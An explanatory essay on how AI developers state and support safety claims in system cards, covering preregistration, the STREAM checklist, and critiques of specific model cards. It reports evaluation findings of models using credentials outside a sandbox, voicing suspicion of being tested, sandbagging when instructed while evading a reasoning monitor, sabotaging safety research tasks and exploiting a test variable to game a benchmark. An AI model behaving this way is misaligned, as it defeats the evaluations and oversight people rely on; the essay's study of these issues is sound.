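# Safety claims in AI system cards: fixing them before testing and supporting them before publication

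## What a safety claim is, and what it means to fix or support one

A system card is a document that an AI developer publishes with a new model to report what the model can do, how the company tested it, what dangers the tests found and which safeguards are in place. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capability, lists "model cards" and "safety cards" as other names for these documents, and notes that developers cite the test results to support important claims about a model's level of risk. The documents vary in length. By the count of the newsletter writer thezvi in *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google issued a 14-page model card for Gemini 4 Argon and a separate safety report of 217 pages. Companies also edit their cards after release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, has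 a log of later changes, including new scores on a health benchmark that the company had misconfigured.

A safety claim is a statement in a system card that a model lacks some dangerous ability, stays below a threshold, has sufficient safeguards, or poses an acceptable risk. Companies rely on these claims when they release models, and outsiders can seldom rerun the tests behind them. Two questions arise about any safety claim. Should the developer have fixed the claim, and the test that could refute it, before seeing the results? What evidence must the developer have when it publishes the claim?

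### From a test result to a published sentence

A card covers one model or a small family. It rests on the developer's safety framework, a standing policy that sets out which dangerous abilities the company watches for, how it tests for them and what it will do if it finds them. A framework works mainly through capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer has said it will add safeguards or hold a model back. OpenAI grades its thresholds High and Critical. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons, which it explains in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It has CB-2 capabilities if it can stand in for the experts whose scarcity holds back the development of new weapons.

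*Path to Astra* (2026) shows how OpenAI went from test scores to a decision to release a model. Under OpenAI's framework, a model meets the Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human intervention, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. OpenAI ran automated benchmarks, had experts direct the model at hardened software, and concluded that GPT-6 Astra met the threshold. It then set out the safeguards such a model needs, tested them, and wrote that they "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" for release. At each step between scores such as 100% on an exploit-writing test and the decision to release, someone at the company made a judgement that the scores alone did not determine.

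Samadi (2026), in *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim*, traces this passage through several companies' documents and finds the same thing in OpenAI's framework, where test results inform the threshold decision but staff base it on all the evidence. Some results do not enter the decision in the same way. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists the evaluations used to assess a threshold separately from "additional informational assessments". OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and from there to the public, and says an internal advisory group and a board committee can review the company's determinations. The same post announces that OpenAI has begun to use safety cases, which are structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

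A low score can mean that a model lacks an ability or that testers failed to elicit it. Elicitation is the use of prompting, tools, extra training and computing budget to get a model to show its full ability. By Samadi's account, OpenAI's framework calls for strong settings, the best available scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools and work in steps) and, where necessary, versions of the model that rarely refuse on safety grounds. It also treats the result of any single round as a lower bound, since someone may later find a better method. The strength of a claim that a model falls short of a threshold therefore depends on how thoroughly testers tried to elicit the ability.

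Whether a safety claim is true can also depend on which version of the model was tested. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers several configurations of one underlying model, including one with the external biological filters off, one with no biological safeguards, and some with full production safeguards. On a test of evading biological screening, an early configuration without the external filters rarely refused. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an update that refused every request. The production configurations had refused throughout, so before the update, the claim "GPT-6.2 Astra refuses such requests" was true of them but not of the early configuration.

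### Five kinds of claim

*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) defines a frontier safety claim as a published assertion about the safety, controllability or societal risk of a highly capable general-purpose model that is liable to inform governance, standards or procurement. The definition is meant for papers at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, but it fits system cards unchanged. The paper lists six types of claim: assessments of a dangerous capability, statements that a model has or has not crossed a threshold, statements that a worrying capability is absent under a given test, claims that mitigations are adequate, claims that the evaluations suffice for release, and claims about the remaining risk. Adding the plain score as the most basic kind and merging the entries about capability leaves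 five kinds.

A measured score records what happened in a test. Anthropic ran Claude Mythos 5.2 through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed-off computing environment), and the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). A rule-out claim uses such results to place a model below a threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, treats the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. OpenAI judged in one card that GPT-6.2 Astra met its High threshold for AI self-improvement but GPT-6.2 Sol did not, according to a passage quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

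OpenAI's sentence about Astra's safeguards is a claim of adequacy, and its truth depends on attackers as well as on the model. Claims that the testing was sufficient often have the least detail. In its model card for Argon, Google wrote that red-team results, from people and programs trying to make the model misbehave, "satisfied required launch thresholds", a phrase thezvi singled out as less than reassuring. It gives neither the results nor the thresholds. The last kind of claim is about the remaining risk, such as Anthropic's assessment that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is "low". Three weeks earlier, in the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had said it was raising this rating from "very low" because of greater uncertainty after disclosures of how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. Evidence about remaining risk can therefore come from well outside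 the tests in the card.

These kinds of claim need very different amounts of support. To say "the model scored 40%", a developer needs an accurate record of which model was tested, which questions were used and what counted as correct. To say that the model is below a threshold, the developer also needs grounds to think that the test tracks the dangerous ability, that elicitation was good enough and that the threshold is in the right place. To say that the model is "safe to release", the developer needs all of this for every serious danger, as well as grounds to think that the safeguards are strong enough against people who want to break them, and a judgement about how much risk is tolerable. Because doubts accumulate, a developer who was 90% sure of each of five independent premises would be only 59% sure of a conclusion that needed all five.

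According to Help Net Security, Mythos 5.2 was more likely than any other recent Claude model to voice suspicion that it was being evaluated, and Anthropic concedes that this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. The 3.1% figure still holds for the scenarios tested, but describing the rate as "low" requires other evidence, and Anthropic points to monitoring during training, outside testing and study of the model's internals.

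Vishwarupe and colleagues distinguish descriptive claims (the model achieves X on a benchmark) from normative ones (the model is safe enough), and they classify a claim by its use. A number becomes part of a normative claim when the card's writers use it to support a conclusion about release, thresholds or mitigation; otherwise it is descriptive. This is why their examples of safety claims include a 94% refusal rate on harmful prompts. The distinction is less clear for thresholds. Checking whether 40% is below 60% is arithmetic, but choosing 60% was a value judgement, which is one reason the date of that choice matters.

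### Two separate demands

Pre-specification means writing down the claim, the test, the threshold and the analysis before the results are in. It becomes preregistration when the developer files a dated copy where others can later check it. A reasonable basis is the evidence a company holds for a claim when it publishes that claim. An outsider would check pre-specification by comparing the date and wording of the plan with those of the results. They would check for a reasonable basis by reading the company's file as it stood on publication day. A correction three weeks later, like the one to Astra's health scores, is welcome but doesn't change what evidence the company held when it first published.

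The ideas of fixing a claim before testing and supporting it before publication are older than AI safety. The practice of fixing the claim first comes from medicine. In 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors announced that its member journals would consider a clinical trial only if the investigators had publicly registered it by the time they began enrolling patients. The requirement for support comes from US advertising law, under which a company must have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. System cards descend from *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), in which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed that a trained model come with a short document describing its intended uses and its performance across different conditions and groups of people. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), Brundage, Avin and colleagues urged developers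 to make verifiable claims, meaning falsifiable statements whose likelihood others can judge from evidence and argument. McCaslin and colleagues combine several of these ideas in a checklist for model reports, which includes an item on what findings would falsify the report's conclusions and whether the developer registered those conditions beforehand.

### An invented claim: Model M

Suppose a developer wants to publish the sentence "Model M does not raise a novice's success at a hazardous laboratory task". The developer has a 200-item test about the task and a threshold of 60%.

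A vague version might read: "Our evaluations indicate that Model M does not meaningfully raise a novice's success at hazardous laboratory tasks." No score could refute this claim. If the score is 45%, the developer can say the model is plainly weak. If it is 75%, the developer can point to the hard items the model still missed and say the help was not meaningful. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi raised this problem with Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2, agreeing with the decision but wanting to know what higher number would have changed it.

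A version that a result could refute might read: "The version of Model M that we plan to release, with its refusal training removed, with web search and with ten attempts at each item, will give a correct final answer to fewer than 120 of the 200 items. If it answers 120 or more correctly, we will not claim that it leaves a novice's success unchanged." Most of the extra words supply the scope statement that Vishwarupe and colleagues want for every safety claim. That statement covers the system tested, the test environment, the components used around the model, and the uncertainty.

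The developer still has to quantify the uncertainty. If the 200 items are a random sample from a larger pool of possible questions, a score of p has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/200). A model that answers 110 items correctly scores 55%, with a standard error of 3.5 percentage points and a 95% interval from about 48% to 62%. It passes on these items, but its true rate on the pool could be above 60%. To keep the whole interval below the 60% threshold, the developer would have to allow at most 106 correct answers.

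Suppose the developer lodges the refutable version with an outside body in March and runs the test in April as planned. Model M answers 82 items, or 41%, and the original sentence goes into the system card. The developer has fully met the demand for pre-specification, but it may still have no reasonable basis for the sentence, because the test scored the model and the sentence is about people. Perhaps the items cover written protocols, while novices fail at the bench because they have nobody who can look at a photograph of a ruined culture and tell them what went wrong, which Model M can do well. The developer therefore needs evidence that low scores on these items go with no benefit to novices, for instance from an uplift study, which compares people who have the model with people who do not. An early real case raised a milder form of the problem. In 2024 OpenAI rated GPT-4o's powers of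 persuasion against thresholds it had registered in advance, and rated voice as low risk and text as marginally medium. Samadi observes that the one-word label "Medium" spreads more easily than the qualifications behind it, and fixing the thresholds early did not prevent that.

Astra's Critical rating is the reverse case, because it has strong support even though one of the main tests was not fixed in advance. After the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of writing exploits for known flaws, OpenAI worried about contamination, meaning that the answers might have been in the training data. It then built a new test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws in V8, a browser component. No plan fixed before the first result could have contained that test in its final form. During the new test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had known about. In expert-led work, it also broke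 out of a hardened browser's sandbox and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account. A working exploit proves that the ability exists, whatever order the tests came in, though one can quibble that the threshold refers to "many" systems and the post describes only a few. Model M's developer cannot rely on this kind of proof, because a rule-out claim rests on what the testers failed to find, and a second test chosen after an unwelcome first score may just be easier.

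## How system cards report results now

To judge a rule-out claim, readers need to know how the testers searched. In August 2025 McCaslin and colleagues set out STREAM, a standard for what developers should report about their tests. It covers only benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule) for chemical and biological dangers. The group took advice from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. They started with chemical and biological misuse because security agencies have long studied it and because there is more agreement about capability thresholds for it than for most other dangers. The first version leaves out uplift studies, red-teaming and cybersecurity tests, though the group expects extending it to other dangers to be fairly easy.

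### The STREAM checklist

STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups. The first group covers the threat: which dangerous ability the test relates to, which scores would rule that ability in or out, and what a typical question looks like. The next two cover how the testers built and graded the test, and how they ran the model, including the exact version, the safeguards switched on and the elicitation. The last three cover the scores with their uncertainty, the comparison with human experts or some other baseline, and the developer's interpretation. No more than 23 criteria normally apply to any one test, because some are alternatives. For instance, the developer should describe either the human graders or the grading model, depending on which it used.

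Criterion 6(ii), in the group on interpretation, matters most for whether anyone could refute a card's conclusion. To meet it, a developer states which results would have changed its conclusion and whether it preregistered those conditions. Preregistration matters because a developer that writes its conditions after testing already knows they were not met. An earlier criterion, on ruling in and ruling out, applies to a single test. Model M's developer could meet that criterion by writing that a score below 60% on the 200 items rules the ability out. To meet 6(ii), it would also have to explain what it would have concluded if the model had scored 55% on that test but two of five red-teamers had got a working protocol from the model.

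STREAM measures how well a developer reports a test, not how good the test is, so a developer could score well by fully describing a poor test. The full description is still useful because an outside biologist can read it and see that the test is poor.

### Three cards from spring 2025

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the STREAM checklist to OpenAI's card for o3, Anthropic's for Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these cards because they were among the most detailed at the time, and some other companies had published no card for their leading model. For most tests, two of the researchers graded the card separately against a written rubric. All three then met to settle disagreements, occasionally by majority vote, and sent their grades to the companies' safety teams for objections.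 All three were grading against a standard they had helped write, and they accept that reasonable observers could grade some items differently.

For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one card met the criterion in part or in full, and for eight of those the best card met it in full. This count is generous because a criterion passes if one developer met it for one test. The cards met a smaller share of the criteria on individual tests. The o3 card met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, at least in part, for a test on laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions on biological risk. For their best-reported tests, the Claude card met 11 of 23 and the Gemini card met 5 of 19.

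No card met the other seven criteria even in part. Reed and colleagues found no example question in any of the three cards, no full account of elicitation, and no concrete conditions that would have falsified a developer's conclusion. The missing examples matter most for private tests. Anthropic described one of its tests as 33 questions on biological weapons and the steps of weaponization, and a reader can't tell whether the model had to look up facts or plan a project. With 33 questions, a score of 50% would also have a standard error of almost nine percentage points.

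Anthropic published a threshold for each benchmark in the Claude 4 card, and OpenAI set "indicative thresholds" internally. But Reed and colleagues could not find an account of how the results would have combined into a higher or lower rating if the model had performed differently. They don't ask for a binding rule, so a developer could publish an indicative set of results that would signal a substantially higher risk and still revise its view as new information arrived.

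The cards also omitted different information. Google gave confidence intervals for its virology scores but no human scores for comparison, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no confidence intervals. Google's chart compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could not tell how it compared with experts. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores to the chart, the model scored higher than the experts on three of six tests and plausibly within the margin of error on the rest. The corrected chart is also flawed, as its caption discloses, because the experts answered the virology test in a harder format than the model did.

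Evidence from human volunteers was even rarer. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers in July 2025 and found that only Anthropic had reported an uplift trial. In that trial, groups had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon, some with only basic internet resources and some with a version of Claude without safeguards. Each group had only eight to ten people, so the trial could detect only large effects.

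### One virology test in two formats

The virology test in the o3 card shows how much a result can depend on question format, a detail most readers would pass over. In SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, a model must work out what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. OpenAI said in the card that it ran the test as multiple choice with one correct answer per question. In that format, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%, so a reader would conclude that the new model was no better at this work.

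SecureBio later published its recommended format, in which the model must select every correct statement and no incorrect one. This is much harder to guess, because four statements have 16 possible combinations and ten have 1,024. In SecureBio's tests with this format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier format may have saturated, meaning that scores had reached a level where the test no longer separated better models from worse ones.

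The version that OpenAI uses today has 322 questions. With that many questions, and treating the two scores as independent, the standard error of the difference is just under four points, so the nine-point gap is a little over twice what chance would typically produce. By the same calculation, the tie at 59% was compatible with a true difference of seven or eight points in either direction, but the o3 card gave no interval to show this. The question set also changed slightly between OpenAI's early version and the final one, so the format may not explain the whole gap.

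SecureBio had not yet published its recommendation, so OpenAI could not have followed it, and nothing suggests that OpenAI chose the easy format to hide progress. But OpenAI didn't explain what that choice might mean for the result, though in the same card it clearly explained why it had converted another test, on laboratory protocols, from multiple choice to open-ended answers.

### How well the evidence supports the claims

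A card can follow a good reporting format and still make claims that its evidence doesn't support. *From Claims to Compliance* (Mahule, ICML 2026) graded 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment on a three-point scale based on OECD policy. It rated 38.1% of them well supported and 20.1% unsubstantiated, with the rest in between. Safety claims had the weakest support, with 26.3% rated well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated.

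These claims came from 68 model cards on Hugging Face, where anyone can publish a model, and from 24 reports by HELM, a Stanford benchmarking project. Many uploaders have no safety team, so the percentages are weak evidence about OpenAI or Anthropic. Mahule's interval for the overall share of well-supported claims, 33.5% to 42.8%, accounts for sampling error but not for the possibility that other graders might judge the claims differently. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), a separate study of 100 Hugging Face cards, found a similar pattern. More than 90% of those cards described the model's architecture and its evaluation metrics. About 65% covered safety evaluation, often superficially.

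*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, compares that June 2026 card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. The researchers found that outsiders could not reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest benchmark results, because these depended on in-house test software, proprietary methods, very large computing budgets or settings that the public interface doesn't offer. They found similar practices at OpenAI and Google.

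Simula's sharpest criticism is about emphasis. Anthropic's card included a finding by UK AISI, the British government's AI testing body, that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. The model had also become worse at resisting prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in material that the model reads) and at handling self-harm. In the Simula researchers' view, Anthropic reported these results quietly beneath a reassuring headline, which they call the clearest sign of a model presented as better than the evidence shows. A sevenfold increase could be alarming or trivial depending on the starting rate, which Simula's summary doesn't give. The criticism of the headline holds either way, because many readers read no further.

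Simula also found that Anthropic had stopped disclosing some details about contaminated training data and added a safeguard that lowers the model's performance on some advanced tasks without notifying the user. It still rated Anthropic above OpenAI and Google for disclosing contamination and for comparing its models with competitors'.

### Claude Opus 5.5: a claim by comparison

Anthropic published its card for Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. In the executive summary, it claims that the model has CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities, meaning it could help with known weapons but not replace the experts needed for new ones. Anthropic's first reason is that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly across the evaluations from Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had already placed below CB-2. The second is that Opus 5.5 had several of the weaknesses that Anthropic had treated as disqualifying Mythos 5.1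 from CB-2.

The threshold was described in words before the test, but the summary gives no score for it and no uncertainty interval for the comparison. The argument is valid, because if Mythos 5.1 is below the threshold and Opus 5.5 is no more capable, Opus 5.5 is below it too. Its strength depends on the judgement about Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had made three weeks earlier with some uncertainty. In June, Anthropic had called the same judgement about Mythos 5 much less clear than before. The phrase "several of the weaknesses" also leaves open the possibility that Opus 5.5 overcame others.

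Anthropic has repeatedly argued this way. In May it concluded that Claude Opus 4.8 did not advance the frontier beyond its most capable model, and in June it reached a similar conclusion about Claude Sonnet 5. In July it placed Claude Opus 5 below the thresholds that Mythos 5 had not crossed, reasoning that the two were about equally capable. These comparisons can hide gradual increases in capability because the reference model changes. Anthropic compared Opus 5 with Mythos 5, and Opus 5.5 with the newer Mythos 5.1. If each new reference model were 5% more capable than the last, the fourth successor would be 22% more capable than the original. No single step would look large, but comparing each model with a fixed score would reveal the total increase.

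Claude Opus 5 looked marginally better than Mythos 5 at virology, according to thezvi in *Claude Opus 5*. Anthropic nonetheless considered it weaker in biology because it checked its own work unproductively and over-engineered its solutions. A user might be able to correct these habits with better instructions or software. A rule-out claim that relies on them therefore depends heavily on elicitation, one of the areas where Reed and colleagues found the 2025 cards inadequate.

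Still, the summary implies something close to a falsification condition. If a later model lost the disqualifying weaknesses, Anthropic would have to find a new argument or change the rating. Anthropic also released Opus 5.5 with the expanded biological safeguards it uses for Fable 5.1, so public safety does not depend on the CB-2 judgement alone.

### GPT-6 Astra: a claim with numbers

OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra as High, but not Critical, for biological and chemical dangers. A model reaches High if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known severe threat. It reaches Critical if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could complete the whole engineering cycle without human intervention.

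The evidence for High includes the same virology test as in the o3 card, now in SecureBio's harder format. OpenAI used SecureBio's data on 36 virologists to estimate what an expert at the 80th percentile would score, and set the indicative threshold at that estimate, 31%. Astra scored 55.78%. With 322 questions, the standard error is about three points, so chance could not plausibly explain the margin.

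Because Astra refuses some biology questions, OpenAI also reports a score of 63.11%, which counts every refusal as a correct answer. SecureBio instead excludes refused questions, and measured 57.8% on a pre-release version. How refusals are counted makes no difference to the virology result, but it does on a 60-question test of tacit laboratory knowledge with a threshold of 80%. Astra scored 63.33% on that test as answered and 90% with refusals counted as correct. OpenAI uses the higher figure, which is the cautious choice when assessing whether a model might be dangerous. On that basis, Astra passed three of four thresholds. OpenAI thinks two of those three tests may be saturated, and says further laboratory studies with people could change the rating.

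The claim that Astra falls short of Critical is the harder one to support. OpenAI used four tests of biological design, three of them new:

| What the model must predict | Indicative threshold | Best score reported for Astra |
|---|---|---|
| How well variants of a viral shell package genetic material | 0.600 (rank correlation) | 0.528 |
| How single mutations change the function of a human protein | 0.60 (mean R²) | 0.40 |
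| Which bat coronaviruses enter which mammals' cells | 0.75 (composite score) | 0.45 |
| Which mutations appear next in an evolving virus and its host | 9.40 (prediction error, lower is better) | 12.58 |

For the three new tests, the best score comes from either Astra or a "helpful-only" version trained not to refuse. No score reached the threshold for its test, and OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat Astra as Critical.

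OpenAI describes the thresholds as preliminary. For each of the new tests, it concedes that setting a threshold is difficult, and cites internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. It had begun work on replacing two older tests before it tested Astra, but the card gives no date for the new thresholds, so readers can't check whether OpenAI set them before it had the scores. This matters for the viral-shell test, where Astra scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. The test has 1,100 sequences to predict, so the sampling error is about 0.02 and the gap is probably real. But if the threshold had been 0.50, Astra would have exceeded it. On the other three tests, the margins are wide enough that a modest change in the threshold would not change the result.

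The conclusion doesn't follow from these scores alone. OpenAI reasons that predicting the effect of a single mutation is much more constrained than designing something new, so a model that does poorly on the first task probably can't do the second. This is plausible if the elicitation was good. However, all four tests concern design, and the experts OpenAI consulted also named creative ideation, help in the laboratory, operational help and laboratory automation as bottlenecks. Weakness in design rules out Critical only if an expert would need the model's help with design.

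Some outside results in the card suggest otherwise. SecureBio found that the helpful-only version produced the first answer it had seen to earn full credit on both parts of a test about evading biological screening, though its experts doubted that the answer would be practical. OpenAI also reports on sandbagging, when a model deliberately underperforms. Astra's score on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge fell from 84.8% to 68.9% when it was told to do badly. When it was also told to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the cases. OpenAI writes that if the model tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". OpenAI saw sandbagging only when it told the model to do it, which is somewhat reassuring, but all four design tests assume that a low score reflects low ability.

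For cybersecurity, OpenAI claims that Astra has the dangerous ability, and the card adds detail to the evidence in the company's earlier post. Experts gave the model a goal, source code and ordinary research tools, but could not offer it ideas. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a browser. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of its normal protections, so they had the model adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra's results were weaker in tests by Irregular, a security company. It solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges, against 34 for OpenAI's previous model, but made no successful attack on a fully hardened target and solved none of the seven hardest challenges. The Critical definition refers to hardened targets, so OpenAI's results support the claim while Irregular's weigh against it. OpenAI published both, and it had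 good reason to give its own more weight, since one verified break-in is stronger evidence about the ability than many failures elsewhere.

### Changes since spring 2025

Reporting has improved in several of the places where Reed and colleagues found it weak. OpenAI now publishes a number for each biological threshold, explains where that number came from, and uses the virology format that separates stronger models from weaker ones. It also describes elicitation more fully. For the expert-led cyber tests, it reports the software, the reasoning setting, the web access and the limit of 64 sub-agents. It explains why it retired old tests. In one of them, OpenAI found by reading transcripts that some interim versions of the model had used the name of a variable in the test environment to work out how many correct answers to look for.

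Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, divides its case about misalignment into eight numbered claims, two of them with sub-claims, and rates most of them with phrases such as "very unlikely" or "somewhat likely". A section on limitations follows. The Opus 5.5 card relies on this report for its rating of catastrophic misalignment risk, so a reader needs both documents. Outside groups, including METR, also tested Opus 5.5 before release, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026).

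Falsification conditions have changed least. OpenAI's card gives thresholds but no rule for combining them. Astra fell below one of the four High thresholds and OpenAI still rated it High, which is sensible as a precaution. But nobody outside the company can tell whether one score above a Critical threshold would have been enough to change the other rating. Anthropic may even be moving away from fixed conditions. *Section 2*, an outsider's summary of part of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, says the safety framework Anthropic adopted in February 2026 puts less emphasis on ruling capabilities in or out and more on overall risk assessments.

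Progress has also been uneven between releases. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, written in late 2025, thezvi contrasted Anthropic's 150 pages with Google's brief overview of its tests for Gemini 3 Pro, and complained that both companies mentioned tests but withheld the results. In *GPT 5.5*, written in 2026, thezvi called OpenAI's card for that model stingy. One reader's complaints are weak evidence, but they fit Simula's finding that similar gaps exist throughout the industry.

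### Why developers withhold detail

The developers withhold details mainly for security. OpenAI describes the safeguards section of the Astra card as a public summary of an internal report containing details that could help attackers. It left out the names of the browser and operating system that Astra broke into because some users may still be running unpatched versions. It also withheld its detailed biological attack scenarios, but showed them to selected outside experts for validation.

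Contamination gives developers another reason to keep test questions private. Reed and colleagues suggest other likely motives that companies are slower to mention. Details of elicitation may be commercially valuable, and staff who weigh all the evidence together may find it hard to write down in advance what would change their minds. McCaslin and colleagues add that testers often work under intense pressure to meet a release date.

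Much of this is reasonable, but there are ways around it. A developer can publish one example question with the pathogen's name removed, which reveals little and contaminates almost none of the test. For more sensitive material, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers give the details to an independent body and print its statement in the card.

These reasons justify some omissions much better than others. An attacker could use a recipe, an unpatched flaw or a description of how a filter works. But it is hard to see how anyone could misuse knowing whether OpenAI surveyed 14 experts before or after it saw Astra's scores, or that Anthropic would have moved Opus 5.5 to CB-2 if a particular weakness had disappeared. OpenAI already publishes its numerical thresholds for biology without apparent harm. The serious objection to falsification conditions is therefore that they are difficult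 to write while the science is unsettled.

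## The case for fixing claims before testing

Several groups of researchers want developers to write such conditions anyway. Their first argument is that a test result supports a claim only if the result would have been less likely had the claim been false. The vague sentence about Model M gets no such support, because its developer could publish it after any score. Suppose instead that the developer has promised to drop the sentence if the model scores above a fixed threshold, and that a harmless model would stay within the threshold nine times in ten and a dangerous one only once in ten. A reader who initially thought the sentence was as likely to be true as false can be 90% confident in it once it is published. Philosophers disagree about whether when a claim was made matters to someone who has all the data, but readers of system cards rarely have all the data.

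McCaslin and colleagues appeal to the same tradition. They say science advances through falsifiable predictions, careful design and enough openness for others to check the work. They complain that model reports often look like scientific papers without meeting that standard.

The other argument is that a developer earns revenue by releasing a model, and its own staff usually choose the standard for release. *PREP-Eval*, a protocol for planning AI evaluations proposed by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, lists what a company in that position could do: report only the benchmarks on which its system does well, test on training data, compare itself only with weaker competitors, or pick the most flattering analysis. Drug companies have the same incentive, and McCaslin and colleagues cite Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market.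 They don't accuse AI developers of anything comparable, but they note that some companies have tested many variants of a model to do well on particular benchmarks, and that similar practices might spread to safety tests.

A standard can shift without anyone cheating. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) points out that evaluators write most criteria for language models in ordinary words, which are easy to reword. For example, a biologist might agree in March that a "usable" protocol is one without serious errors. When she reads the model's answers in April, with a release date approaching, she might sincerely decide that one missing step is serious.

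### How far the advocates go

The advocates agree on the principle, but their proposals differ. Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, wrote for researchers who train models to forecast outcomes, not for companies releasing chatbots. They propose a short voluntary form and allow researchers to depart from it if they say so. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, suggest that journals and conferences make preregistration compulsory for AI research because policymakers rely on it.

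RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) is closer to system cards because its intended readers include companies whose general-purpose models fall under the systemic-risk rules of the EU's AI Act. According to Carro and colleagues, RAND recommends preregistration as a gold standard at the design stage but gives few details on how to do it. PREP-Eval is meant to supply those details.

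In *EVALUATION CARDS*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) extracted 730 recommendations from 52 papers on AI evaluation and used them to build a framework that includes preregistering an evaluation's design. Their working platform, however, collects information that developers have already published, so it leaves commitments made before a test to separate registries. The review is good evidence that preregistration is a common idea in the literature, but weaker evidence that it works, because the reviewers did not test the recommendations they sorted.

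Few evaluators have adopted preregistration. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), itself a preregistered study, calls the practice "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation. The UK AI Security Institute is an exception. According to Carro and colleagues, the institute has reported that preregistration speeds up its evaluations while maintaining their quality. By contrast, in survey evidence cited by Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams, researchers found that preregistration made projects longer and more stressful, but they still recommended it.

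### What a plan has to contain

A plan first states the claim, in the words the developer hopes to publish, and the exact version of the model. Companies often keep training a model during testing, so a name like "Model M" does not identify the version. In the physics study, the test software checked the version name returned after every request against the registered one and stopped if they differed.

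The developer then lists the test items, or the rule for sampling them, and describes the elicitation. For a rule-out claim, the developer has to set a minimum elicitation effort, because trying less hard produces a more reassuring score. The developer also has to fix the number of runs, or testers could stop when the average looked good. In the physics study, each model ran five times on each task.

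Scoring rules can change a conclusion even when the model and the questions stay the same. *Safety Under Scaffolding* gave the same items to the same models in two formats. On sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, GPT-5.2 scored highest with multiple-choice answers and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest with open-ended ones. A company that had seen both rankings could truthfully publish either. The researchers removed traces of the software setup from the answers before scoring so that graders would not know which condition they were judging.

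Exclusions need the same care. That study borrowed the medical practice of intention-to-treat analysis, which keeps every case in its assigned group whatever goes wrong afterwards. A tester who drops crashed or refused attempts after reading them can change the score without changing any answers.

Evaluators also need to fix the threshold and the treatment of uncertainty before testing. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that researchers decide before the analysis how large an effect would matter in practice. For red-teaming, *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends that evaluators register the rate of harmful behaviour they want to be able to detect. If red-teamers make 300 independent attempts and get no harmful answer, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. To be equally confident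 that it is below one in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 attempts with no harmful answer. Without a target rate in the plan, "we found no failures" sounds equally good after 300 attempts or 30,000.

Finally, the plan gives the decision that follows from each possible result. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti could not find this part in the cards from 2025.

Testers can only learn how to elicit an ability by trying, so a developer may not be able to specify the elicitation before touching the model. Hofman and colleagues solve a similar problem with two registrations. Before training anything, the researcher registers the question, outcome, data, metric and comparison. After training and tuning, but before opening the final test data, the researcher registers the finished method, declares any earlier access to those data, and lists changes to the first plan. A developer could likewise register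 the claim, threshold and decisions first, tune its prompts on practice items, and then register the elicitation before anyone opens the real test.

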